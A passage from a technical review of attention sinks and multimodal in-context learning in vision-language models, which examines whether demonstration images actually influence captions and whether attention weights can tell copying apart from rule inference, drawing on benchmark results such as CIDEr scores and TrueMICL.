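where $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of extreme dimensions, numbers 1415 and 2533 in this model. An image token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. With 4,096 entries, such a value means that a single entry makes up at least 9.8% of the vector's squared length, when an even share would be 0.02%.

Kang and colleagues blocked attention from text to these sink tokens and tested the model on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking equally many random image tokens lowered it significantly. They acknowledge that they blocked the sinks consistently but drew new random tokens at every layer, which somewhat favours their conclusion. They also measured the length of the vector that each token adds to the text positions, which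 takes the value vectors into account. This length was much smaller for the sinks than for other image tokens.

The sinks' locations are weaker evidence. In COCO photographs, 93.7% of the sinks lie in the background, but so do 90.5% of all image tokens.

Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention on sinks to the other image tokens, in heads that already focused on the image. This modestly improved LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.5, and its score on the general test MME rose from 1,495.5 to 1,513.8. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. When they made the same change in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored 0.0 on all three benchmarks they tried.

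The procedure that caused that collapse takes attention from every sink token, including text tokens such as the start token, so the collapse doesn't show that image sinks carry something essential. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar change in all heads, which took attention only from image sinks, left accuracy flat in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that taking attention from the start token caused the collapse, and a model can need such a token even if it carries no information about the prompt.

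Zhang and colleagues also explain what makes an image token a sink. They studied ten models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using questions about small details in large photographs, and found that a sink's key points in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. That text sink is usually the first token of the prompt. To compare the two, they first subtract the average image key from each. With *a* for what remains of the image token's key and *s* for what remains of the text sink's, the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

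$$\cos(a,s)=\frac{a\cdot s}{|a|\,|s|}$$

This measure separated sinks from other image tokens in all seven models that had strong sinks, with an AUC of at least 0.99. The size of the hidden state, which is close to the earlier criterion, worked in four of the seven models and failed in the Gemma-4 family.

They then edited the keys. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the image sinks' keys cut these sinks' share of the attention to the image from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving the text sink's key to eight random image tokens raised those tokens' share from zero to 97%. So a token's key alone can make it collect attention, whatever its image patch shows.

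A gentler version of the edit, which moved the sinks' attention back to the text sink, changed accuracy by at most three points in the four models with strong sinks and ordinary attention. The value vectors explain why the change was so small. The table compares the sinks' share of the attention to the image with the length of the vector they add to the layer's output, as a fraction of the output's length.

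| Model | Image sinks: share of image attention | Image sinks: relative contribution | Text sink: relative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

Gemma-4-12B is similar to the other models in the attention column but very different in the contribution column, where values can exceed 1 because other tokens partly cancel a contribution. Most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The text sink falls outside this window, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the next-word probabilities over 100 times as much as removing the sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B. A long prompt with many demonstrations would also push the opening tokens out of such a window, though Zhang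 and colleagues tested only single images.

Other sinks seem to carry content even in models with ordinary attention. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traces a second group in LLaVA-1.5-7B to the vision encoder, where three to five tokens per image have unusually long vectors. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes encoder sinks from those that arise in the language model. In LLaVA, each encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average and each language-model sink 1.27%, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

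Attention weights therefore barely distinguish the two groups, but the encoder sinks hold information about the whole picture. Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the language model in isolation and read the words they produced. For photographs of cats, encoder sinks produced cat-related words far more often than other tokens did. The model did well on questions about a simple scene as a whole when these few tokens were its only image input, but it did better on questions about local details without them.

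This finding makes the gains from moving attention harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues redistribute the freed attention among the remaining image tokens in proportion to the attention each already has. Their criterion uses different dimensions from the ones that mark encoder sinks. If it leaves the encoder sinks in place, each would receive about seven times as much of the freed attention as an ordinary token, which may account for some of the improvement.

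However, the evidence on encoder sinks conflicts. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that the language model mostly does not use them. Its results are consistent with the other evidence that sinks arising in the language model carry little content, since the input vectors of these sinks are more than 0.95 similar across photographs.

### The start token among the anchors

OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS don't put image tokens in the text sequence, so visual sinks can't affect ACAR directly. The start token can affect it, because Li and colleagues count that token as an anchor. But the start token can't gather information from the demonstrations. Because it comes first, the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, and no image precedes it, so its hidden states are the same whatever demonstrations follow.

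The start token may nevertheless take most of the attention. In the middle layers of the ordinary-attention models that Zhang and colleagues measured, the text sink received 49 to 77% of the attention from the question. Suppose the start token in the bus prompt receives 0.60 and each of the 20 demonstration tokens, whether anchor or ordinary word, receives 0.01. The seven anchors, which include the start token, then have a mean of (0.60 + 0.06)/7 = 0.094, and ACAR is 9.4. Without the start token, ACAR is 1. A high ACAR could therefore come entirely from a token that contains no information about the demonstrations.

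The rise of ACAR with depth doesn't exclude this. In Zhang and colleagues' models with ordinary attention, the text sink received more attention than any other text token in every layer from about a third of the way up. The stability of the pattern doesn't exclude it either. Li and colleagues found the same anchors whatever demonstrations they used, but *SAGE* (2026) treats that kind of insensitivity to the prompt as the mark of a sink.

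Reporting ACAR separately for the start token, the image markers, the full stops and the closing markers would remove the start token's effect, but it wouldn't show whether the other tokens carry content, since a full stop can be a sink too. Blocking attention to a token wouldn't settle this either, because the model may depend on a sink for stability.

A better test would keep the attention weights and exchange the content. Take a second prompt in which the boats' caption reads "Two trains at a station." Record the value vectors at its full stop and closing marker, then insert them at positions 20 and 21 of the original prompt from layer 15 onwards, with the ordinary caption words hidden. If $v_j$ and $v'_j$ are the original and inserted value vectors, the immediate change in a head's output at position *t* is

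$$\Delta o_t=\sum_{j\in\{20,21\}}A_{tj}\,(v'_j-v_j)$$

If these two tokens are anchors, the caption of the bus should become more likely to mention trains or stations. If they are sinks, the caption should stay about the same despite their high attention weights. Exchanging two ordinary caption words, left visible for this test, would show whether full stops and markers behave differently from other words. Exchanging the start token would change nothing, because its value vectors are the same in both prompts.

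## Whether the demonstration images influence the caption

Each demonstration contains a photograph as well as a caption, and a photograph of a dog could in principle affect how a model describes a bus. Finding out whether it does involves three questions: whether the architecture contains a route from the dog photograph to the positions that generate the caption, whether the model puts attention weight on the tokens along that route, and whether the caption changes when someone swaps the photograph for another. The answers can differ, because a route may carry almost no information, and a model may put a lot of attention weight on an image and still write the same caption without it.

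### The route through the demonstration's caption

In Flamingo-style models, the per-image mask means the dog photograph can influence the new caption only indirectly. Its visual information must first reach the text at positions 3 to 11 through cross-attention, then pass from that text to the colon at position 24 through self-attention.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, argue that this indirect route weakens the influence of the demonstration images, because self-attention alone can't easily pass visual information to the new caption. (The paper, first titled *Understanding and Improving In-Context Learning on Vision-language Models*, was presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025.) Alayrac and colleagues, who designed the mask, describe the route more optimistically, saying that the dependence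 on all previous images remains through self-attention.

Both descriptions are correct about the architecture, but it determines only what information can flow, not how much does. Attention weights in these models don't show how much the images contribute either. If the colon token attends to "dog" at position 6 with a weight of 0.1, the value vector at that position combines the word with whatever the photograph added to it, and the weight doesn't separate the two.

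LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen-VL have no such mask, so every later position can attend directly to the dog's visual tokens. If the mask were the main obstacle, removing the demonstration images should hurt these models more. Chen and colleagues checked this with Qwen-VL on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. At 4 shots, its accuracy was 74.0% with the images and 75.6% without them. At 16 shots, it was 72.3% with them and 75.9% without. So at least one model that can attend directly to the demonstration images gained nothing from them on this task. Chen and colleagues mention training methods and data as other possible causes.

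### Blank and missing photographs

To test how images influence the output, Chen and colleagues altered the prompts of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, both with 9 billion parameters. They chose the demonstrations at random. In one condition they replaced the demonstration images with plain white ones, in another they removed the demonstration images but kept the captions, and in a third they removed the query image instead. They scored the generated captions on COCO using CIDEr.

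| Prompt | OpenFlamingo, 4 shots | OpenFlamingo, 32 shots | IDEFICS, 4 shots | IDEFICS, 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.2 | 100.5 | 97.5 | 105.6 |
| White demonstration images | 89.3 | 96.9 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| No demonstration images | 87.3 | 98.9 | 67.8 | 90.7 |
| No query image | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

OpenFlamingo loses between 1 and 5 points without real demonstration images across the four prompt lengths tested. Some of that loss is noise, since the paper reports two different scores for the same unaltered 4-shot setting, 91.2 in one table and 89.8 (the mean of five runs) in another.

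On question answering, neither model lost more than three points when the demonstration photographs were white or missing, and OpenFlamingo often improved slightly. As in captioning, removing the query image hurt accuracy far more, though the loss was smaller. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, OpenFlamingo's 4-shot accuracy fell from 39.6% to 20.4% without the query image. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, but it has almost no information for captioning a photograph it can't see.

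At 4 shots, IDEFICS lost 30 points, nearly a third of its captioning score, without the demonstration photographs. This doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the demonstration images barely matters. The loss may come from the missing content or from breaking the alternation of images and text that the model knows from training. White images help to separate these two reasons because they keep the alternation. The table below shows how much of the loss is due to each.

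| Loss in CIDEr for IDEFICS | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From replacing photographs with white images | 8.7 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| From then deleting the white images | 21.0 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 6.1 |

The second row measures the effect of the broken format, not of what the photographs showed, because a white image shows nothing. This effect shrinks as the prompt grows. The first row is the better estimate of what the content contributes, and it stays between 7 and 10 points at every length. It may still be too high, because a series of white images is also unlike the training data. Four demonstrations raise IDEFICS from 48.6 to 97.5, and replacing their photographs with white images removes about 18% of that gain.

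An average score can stay the same while the individual captions change. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the model's internal states with and without the demonstration images. At each generation step, they computed the cosine similarity between the two runs' final-layer hidden states at the last position, which determine the next token. Removing the demonstration images left the hidden states around 90% similar to the originals, while removing the query image made them much less similar.

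The contrast between the two conditions is informative, but 90% similarity still leaves a sizable difference. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 45% as long as either one. Depending on its direction, such a difference could change a word or leave the caption as it was. Comparing the captions for each prompt would show whether they changed.

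### Photographs with the wrong captions

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues, though designed to study the text, gives much stronger evidence that the demonstration images can matter. They replaced each demonstration's answer with an answer to the same question from elsewhere in the data. All captioning demonstrations share one instruction, so each photograph was presumably paired with a real caption of a different photograph.

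| CIDEr on COCO | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, matching captions | 91.2 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 100.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, other captions | 85.0 | 95.0 | 97.4 | 99.7 |
| IDEFICS, matching captions | 97.5 | 101.9 | 103.0 | 105.6 |
| IDEFICS, other captions | 84.1 | 64.8 | 52.7 | 53.4 |

In both the last row and the white-image condition, IDEFICS receives 32 captions of randomly chosen scenes unrelated to the query image. The main difference is that the captions accompany unrelated photographs in the last row and white images in the other condition. The score is 96.8 with white images and 53.4 with unrelated photographs, so the content of the photographs lowers the score by about 43 points.

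IDEFICS has the per-image mask, so this influence must have reached the caption indirectly, through the text tokens beside each photograph.

Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, found the same effect in IDEFICS-9B when they paired captions with random photographs. With matching photographs, common words and phrases appeared about as often in the model's output as in the demonstrations, but with mismatched ones the model overused the most frequent phrases, more so with 32 shots than with 4. They suggest that the mismatch makes the model's output more generic. If none of the captions in the prompt describe their photographs, a caption that ignores the query image fits the pattern quite well.

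In the same study, Baldassini and colleagues found that demonstrations without photographs improved captioning by an average of 31 points over no demonstrations, and photographs added another 20. In question answering, removing or mixing up the photographs lowered scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Their broad conclusion that text drives in-context learning therefore holds better for question answering than for captioning, where photographs account for about two fifths of the total improvement. That share includes the effect of breaking the prompt format, because they deleted the images instead of replacing them with blank ones.

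With 32 shots, mismatched captions barely affect OpenFlamingo's output, but demonstration photographs that resemble the query image can still influence it. A copying experiment by Yang and colleagues showed this for an earlier version of the model. An ablation with randomly chosen photographs would miss that influence.

### Seven models on three captioning benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from two models with cross-attention. Dos Santos and colleagues widened the comparison to seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They tested them on the validation sets of COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps, which includes objects rare in COCO. All demonstrations came from COCO's training set. For each query image, they retrieved the most similar training photographs and placed the closest match last. They scored the captions with CIDEr-D, a version of CIDEr with safeguards against inflated scores.

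One purpose of the study was to compare models trained on documents that mix several images with text to models trained on single image-text pairs. InstructBLIP, which is in the second group, compresses each image with a module that takes an instruction into account. The study used two versions of InstructBLIP, one with the language model FlanT5-XL and the other with Vicuna-7B.

| Model | Mixed documents in training | Effect of more demonstrations | Effect of removing their photographs |
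|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | Yes | Better | Little change |
| Idefics2, base | Yes | Better | Sharp drop, mainly with few shots |
| Idefics2, instruction-tuned | Yes | Better, but ends below the base version | Milder than for the base version |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | Yes | Stable | Better |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No | Worse, zero from 8 shots | Better |
| InstructBLIP FlanT5-XL | No | Worse, then level from about 8 shots | Better |
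| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | No | Keeps getting worse | Sharp drop, mainly with few shots |

The last column mixes several effects. LLaVA-1.5 turns each photograph into 576 visual tokens, so eight demonstrations and a query image take up 5,184 tokens, more than its language model's context window of 4,096. Length alone could explain why its score falls to zero, and why the model does better when only the captions remain. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that the images distract the language model. That is also possible, but deleting the images shortens the input too, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

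Blacking out the photographs keeps the prompt's length and format. Most of the models scored about the same with black images as with the originals across numbers of shots. Both versions of InstructBLIP did better with black images on Flickr30K and NoCaps, though their scores still declined as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers conclude that the models don't "see" the images in the context and rely mainly on text.

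Replacing the demonstration photographs changed InstructBLIP's score, which suggests that the photographs influenced its captions and made them worse. An experiment that tests only whether demonstration images improve captions would count this as a failure to use the images, although it is also an influence, like the 43-point effect in IDEFICS.

### Less use of demonstrations after instruction tuning

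Instruction tuning is additional training on tasks phrased as requests. In Idefics2, it improved captioning without demonstrations and made the model less sensitive to prompt wording. With demonstrations, however, the instruction-tuned version scored about 20 CIDEr-D points below the base version. Dos Santos and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the model follows instructions better but relies less on demonstrations.

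The attention weights are consistent with that interpretation. The base version attends to the demonstration captions in its later layers, but the instruction-tuned version seemed not to attend to anything in the middle of the prompt after the first layer. But a lower CIDEr-D score can also come from a change of style, because the metric gives higher scores to captions phrased like COCO's. A model can learn that style from demonstrations, though one that has learned to describe pictures differently may not switch after five examples.

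The older IDEFICS model makes it doubtful that instruction tuning generally lowers scores. In Chen and colleagues' tables for IDEFICS-9B with random demonstrations, the base version goes from 48.6 without demonstrations to 105.0 with 32, while the instruction-tuned version goes from 124.2 to 132.9. The tuned version scores higher both with and without demonstrations, but they add only 9 points to its score, compared with 56 for the base version. In both generations, the tuned model gains less from demonstrations than the base model does. Part of the reason may be that the tuned models start closer to the best score they can reach.

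### Attention by layer and by type of token

Dos Santos and colleagues measured attention in five of the seven models. They left out OpenFlamingo, which has no image tokens in its text sequence, and InstructBLIP FlanT5-XL, whose language model isn't decoder-only. In each layer, they measured group attention from the generated tokens to one segment of the prompt, such as the third photograph or its caption, and averaged it over prompts and heads.

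The attention maps differ between models. LLaVA-1.5 gave more attention to visual tokens in its early layers than in its middle ones, and it ignored the demonstrations' text. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave hardly any attention to the demonstration images. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B spread its attention evenly in the early layers and concentrated it on images in the middle and final ones, while ignoring the captions. Dos Santos and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's pattern to its training, which kept the language model frozen. A language model that trains together with the images can learn to process them in its first layers.

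A second set of plots shows the average attention per visual token at each layer, for different numbers of shots. In most models, attention is highest in the early layers, falls sharply, peaks again in the middle layers and rises near the end. The shape of the curve hardly changes as demonstrations are added. However, the researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides differences in the overall amount of attention. If the visual tokens received half as much attention at every layer in a 5-shot prompt as in a 1-shot prompt, the two curves would look identical.

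These curves also cover more than the caption. The formula for them is

$$a_V=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\le N}\sum_{j\in V}\bar a_{ij}$$

where $\bar a_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives position *j*, averaged over heads and prompts, *V* is the set of visual tokens and *N* is the length of the whole sequence. The sum over *i* includes every position in the prompt, so it counts the attention that visual tokens pay to one another. With hundreds of visual tokens and a caption of ten or twenty words, the generated words contribute very little to it. For the influence on the caption, the maps by segment are the more relevant measure.

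### Attention to black images

If attention to a photograph measures how much a model uses it, that attention should change when a black rectangle replaces the photograph. Dos Santos and colleagues compared the two in 5-shot prompts for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B and both versions of Idefics2, and saw no substantial difference between the attention maps. The models gave the black images about the same share of attention as the real photographs, in about the same layers.

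For the base version of Idefics2, the captioning scores hardly changed either. In the early layers, its attention to the last few demonstration images was thus much the same whether or not they showed anything. Sinks could be one reason, since they attract attention whatever their patch shows. The study didn't check whether the attention fell on sinks or was spread over the whole image.

When black images replaced the demonstration photographs, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B's attention map stayed the same, but its scores on Flickr30K and NoCaps improved. This is the study's clearest evidence against using attention as a measure of influence. Someone reading only the map would conclude that the model relies heavily on images, and could not tell that the content of the demonstration images made the captions worse.

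The value vectors explain how this can happen. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, split the effect of demonstrations on an attention layer's output into a shift in the weights, a shift in the values, the interaction of the two, and the information that the demonstration tokens contribute directly. When a black image replaces a photograph, the number of tokens stays the same, so three terms are enough. With $A_j$ and $v_j$ for the weight and value of token *j* before the replacement, and $A'_j$ and $v'_j$ for those after it, the change in the output is

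$$\Delta o=\sum_j (A'_j-A_j)\,v_j+\sum_j A_j\,(v'_j-v_j)+\sum_j (A'_j-A_j)(v'_j-v_j)$$

If the weights don't change, the first and third terms are zero, but the second can still be large. Suppose the dog photograph receives a total weight of 0.10 before and after, and its average value vector changes from (3, 1) to (0, 1). The head's output changes by (−0.3, 0), while the attention map stays the same.

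The comparison can miss changes in attention because the maps are averaged over heads and prompts and use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 2% to 3% is hard to see. If one head shifted its attention away from the black images and another shifted towards them, the average would hide both changes. Each segment also covers a whole photograph, so attention could move from the dog to the sand without changing the segment's total. A finer comparison would compute the difference between the two attention matrices for each prompt and head before averaging.

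If the content of the photograph has much effect, the attention weights should change somewhat, because each layer computes its queries and keys from hidden states that the photograph has already altered. Maps that look the same in every layer are therefore some evidence that the influence was small. The evidence is weak, however, because in InstructBLIP an influence large enough to show in the scores did not visibly change the maps.

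### When the captions make the photographs redundant

A demonstration photograph and its caption contain overlapping information. Once the prompt includes the caption "A dog on a beach.", the dog photograph adds details that the new caption doesn't need. The overlap matters more when the demonstrations resemble the query image. If the query image shows a bus and the retrieved captions all mention buses, those captions supply the likely subject and the usual phrasing. Blacking out the demonstration photographs may then have little effect on the new caption, even in a model that could have used them.

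Dos Santos and colleagues retrieved similar photographs in all their experiments, so the images had little to add. Baldassini and colleagues found some support for this explanation. With random demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B wrote worse captions when they removed or mixed up the photographs, but with retrieved demonstrations they saw no significant loss at 16 shots.

Chen and colleagues got a different result. They also used IDEFICS-9B, with 16 demonstrations retrieved by image similarity, and removing the photographs lowered the COCO score from 108.9 to 79.5. Differences in prompt format might explain the discrepancy, because this model is very sensitive to missing images. Keeping the retrieved captions but replacing their photographs with white images would have been a better test, but Chen and colleagues report results with white images only for random demonstrations.

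Photographs can also influence a caption before the model runs, by determining which captions enter the prompt. For OpenFlamingo at 32 shots, retrieval by image similarity raised the COCO score from 100.5 to 109.1, and most of the gain remained when Chen and colleagues deleted the retrieved photographs (107.7). They concluded that similar photographs help mainly by bringing in relevant captions. To select by text as well, they had the model draft a caption and looked for demonstrations with similar wording. At 4 shots, the score was 89.8 with random demonstrations, 93.5 with similar photographs and 99.8 with similar captions. This influence does not appear in any attention matrix because it happens during retrieval.

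The choice of task also limits these findings. A captioning model can already describe a photograph, and the demonstrations mainly show it the expected style, which the captions alone convey. The same holds for ordinary visual questions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* that Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% on VQAv2 without demonstrations, 78.7% with text-only ones and 79.1% with complete ones.

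The same model does much worse without the demonstration images on tasks built to require them. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that shuffling the images also lowers the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on such tasks. A model whose captions don't depend on the demonstration images may therefore still be able to use them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) calls it contested whether current models genuinely learn from visual demonstrations, since apparent gains can also come from copying, matching or majority voting.

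## Whether attention distinguishes copying from reasoning

A model can answer correctly after a few demonstrations without having learned anything new from them. It may have copied a demonstration's answer that happened to be correct, or done a task it already knew from training. If these behaviours left different patterns in the attention weights, researchers could tell them apart by reading the weights. The table lists four behaviours and the pattern we would expect from each.

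| Behaviour | What the model does | Expected attention |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeats a word or phrase from a demonstration's answer | A large weight on that word, just before the model writes it |
| Imitating format or style | Takes length, phrasing or punctuation from the demonstrations and the content from elsewhere | Weight spread over many demonstrations, mainly when the model writes function words or stops |
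| Recognising a known task | Identifies which familiar task the prompt calls for, then does it as it learned to in training | Weight on the demonstrations at the end of the prompt, then mostly on the query image |
| Inferring a new rule | Works out an unfamiliar relation between images and answers, then applies it to the query image | Each demonstration's answer attends to the part of its image that decides it, and the end of the prompt attends to those answers or image parts |

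An ordinary captioning prompt doesn't contain a new rule. One could build a prompt that does, for instance by captioning each photograph with only the name of its leftmost object.

The attention patterns expected from copying and reasoning overlap. A model that infers a rule may reach an answer that also appears in a demonstration, and may then attend to that word just as a copying model would.

### One attention row, two explanations

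Suppose the model writes "A red bus in a harbour" after a prompt that contains "Two boats in a harbour." In a model with one shared sequence, the attention row just before the new "harbour" gives 0.40 to the same word in the boats' caption and 0.30 to the query image. The query image could show a bus on a quay or a bus in an ordinary street. The numbers below are invented for these two cases, on the assumption that only "harbour" and "street" are possible as the next word and that the rest of the prompt favours neither.

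| | Bus on a quay | Bus in a street |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "harbour" in the caption | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weight on the query image | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Caption's effect on the score of "harbour" minus "street" | +2 | +2 |
| Image's effect on the same difference | +1 | −1 |
| Probability of "harbour" | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Probability without the boats' caption | 0.73 | 0.27 |

For the photograph of the quay, the model uses a relevant caption to describe something the image also shows, while for the photograph of the street it copies the word "harbour" from the caption even though the image contradicts it. The ratio of image attention to caption attention is 0.75 in both cases, because the difference between them lies in the value vectors of the image tokens. Deleting the caption would distinguish the two cases, since the model would still write "harbour" for the quay but would switch to "street"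 for the street.

Trained models show a similar overlap. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, studied tasks in which the right answer is always one of the labels in the prompt. They trained two-layer networks on artificial data with eight labelled examples and a query, and found that two kinds of attention head did the work. A previous-token head passes information from each token to the next, so that a label's position also holds a description of its example. An induction head then compares the query with these descriptions and attends to the label that matches. The strength of an induction head is

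$$\text{IndStrength}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}A_{tj}$$

where *t* is the query's position and *P* is the set of labels whose examples belong to the same class as the query. Switching off the strongest induction head cut accuracy from 97.0% to 6.2%.

They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with an image-naming task in which guessing scores 50%. Switching off the five strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, a loss of eight correct answers on a test of only 50 queries. When they trained the model further on this task, it always answered with one of the labels in the prompt, and training changed only which label it gave.

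The model copied both when it was right and when it was wrong. Induction strength rose with accuracy, but computing induction strength requires knowing which demonstrations match the query. In captioning, several demonstrations may be partly relevant, and there is no list of the words the new caption may reuse from them.

### Evidence from the answers

Copying is easier to find in a model's output than in its attention. In 2024, Baldassini and colleagues counted how often IDEFICS-9B's whole output matched a demonstration's answer word for word, leaving out yes-or-no answers. It almost never did when the demonstrations were random. When they were retrieved and ordered with the most similar last, the model repeated the last answer in 12% of visual questions, whatever the number of shots. In captioning, it repeated the last caption in 24% of cases with 4 shots and 4% with 32.

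The most similar demonstration was also the most recent, so Baldassini and colleagues reversed the order. The model then repeated the last answer less often, but it still favoured recent demonstrations over similar ones. Some of the repeated answers were presumably correct, since similar photographs often have the same answer.

They also compared the model with a voting rule that doesn't use a language model at all. Each demonstration votes for its own answer $R_i$, with a weight that grows with its similarity $S_i$ to the query, and the rule picks

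$$\arg\max_R \sum_{i:\,R_i=R} e^{S_i}$$

In image classification with 16 shots, the rule did about as well as IDEFICS with the same demonstrations. In captioning, it did worse than IDEFICS with random demonstrations, so repeating a whole caption can't explain the model's captioning scores. Earlier experiments on shortcuts with similar photographs suggest that repeating phrases might explain more.

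In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether demonstrations from another dataset help a model, as they should if it has learned how to do the task. They tested OpenFlamingo and Idefics2 on OK-VQA and on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in photographs. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the query's own dataset, but demonstrations from the other dataset helped little or not at all. Retrieved demonstrations worked better than randomly selected ones when they came from the query's own dataset, but worse when they came from the other dataset.

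Answer format could explain much of this difference. The scoring required an exact match with a short reference answer, and OpenFlamingo lost points for correct answers that used two words instead of one. Demonstrations from the same dataset show the expected format, so they can raise the score without teaching the model anything about the images.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues then tested newer models, namely Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For models that write out their reasoning, each demonstration included a written rationale that the tested model had generated itself. Demonstrations with rationales worked better than demonstrations with only answers. On M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions, LLaVA-CoT scored 42.3% with eight answer-only demonstrations and 51.0% with eight that included rationales, but it scored 56.3% with no demonstrations.

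Across three reasoning datasets, the best few-shot score beat the zero-shot score in 15 of 42 comparisons and tied in two. The largest gain was 3.3 points, even though taking the best of four shot counts favours the demonstrations. In the two models tested with better rationales, using reference explanations or dropping demonstrations that the model had answered wrongly changed scores by at most 2.4 points in either direction.

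The gains on OK-VQA were larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash without written reasoning rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, and Llama-3.2-11B from 20.1% to 44.0%. OK-VQA scoring compares the wording of answers with reference answers, whereas a language model judged the answers on the reasoning datasets, so format imitation may again partly explain the gains.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that current models don't use demonstrations effectively. However, all these questions have a definite answer without demonstrations. If the prompt contains no new rule, a score that stays flat as demonstrations are added can't show that the model would fail to infer one.

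### Tasks that need the demonstration images

Chen, Liu and colleagues designed TrueMICL so that the demonstration images would be necessary. It has 860 samples across seven tasks. In Clock Math, for example, a demonstration might show a clock and give the product of the two numbers its hands point to, and the model must infer that it should multiply. The question is worded neutrally so that it doesn't reveal the rule.

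They tested each model with no demonstrations, with only the text of four demonstrations, and with four complete demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B and for GPT-4o, which they tested on six of the tasks.

| Task | Qwen2-VL, none | Qwen2-VL, text only | Qwen2-VL, complete | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the arithmetic operator | 13.7 | 18.7 | 67.3 | 8 | 100 |
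| Clock Math | 24.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 | 2 | 87 |
| Name the odd colour or shape | 41.3 | 46.3 | 86.7 | 26 | 99 |
| Count objects of one kind | 34.3 | 41.7 | 86.0 | 4 | 96 |
| Sudoku | 88.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 94 | 100 |
| Complete a palindrome | 30.3 | 38.3 | 96.0 | 33 | 97 |
| Name a new film character | 23.0 | 24.3 | 83.3 | – | – |

On most tasks, the images raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy far more than the text did. When Chen, Liu and colleagues added the images, Idefics3's average score rose from 29% to 42% and Phi-3.5-Vision's from 28% to 45%, which were smaller gains than Qwen2-VL's. GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, solved nearly everything with four demonstrations.

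Captioning scores did not reveal this ability. On COCO, Qwen2-VL's CIDEr score was 120.1 with no demonstrations, 119.9 with text-only demonstrations and 120.2 with complete ones.

TrueMICL still mixes several behaviours. Sudoku requires little learning from the demonstrations, since Qwen2-VL solves 88% of the puzzles without them. A model can name a film character by copying the name beside the matching face, which is also the correct method. Finding an arithmetic operator comes closest to inferring a rule, because the right number needn't appear in the prompt.

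*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* points out that a model can learn other unfamiliar tasks, such as flipping answer labels or replying "I don't know", from the text of the demonstrations alone. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) sets 102 tasks in which the model must recover a rule, procedure or pattern from visual or mixed material, and reports that current models struggle to do so reliably.

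### Inside the odd-one-out task

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Yu Wang and Sharon Li examined attention during a task of this kind. Each image shows objects in two colours and two shapes, with one colour and one shape in the minority. The demonstrations imply whether the answer should name the minority colour or the minority shape, a rule Wang and Li call the task mapping. They also wrote a version of every puzzle that describes the same objects in words, and tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

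| Model | Text, 0 shots | Images, 0 shots | Text, 4 shots | Images, 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 78.8 |

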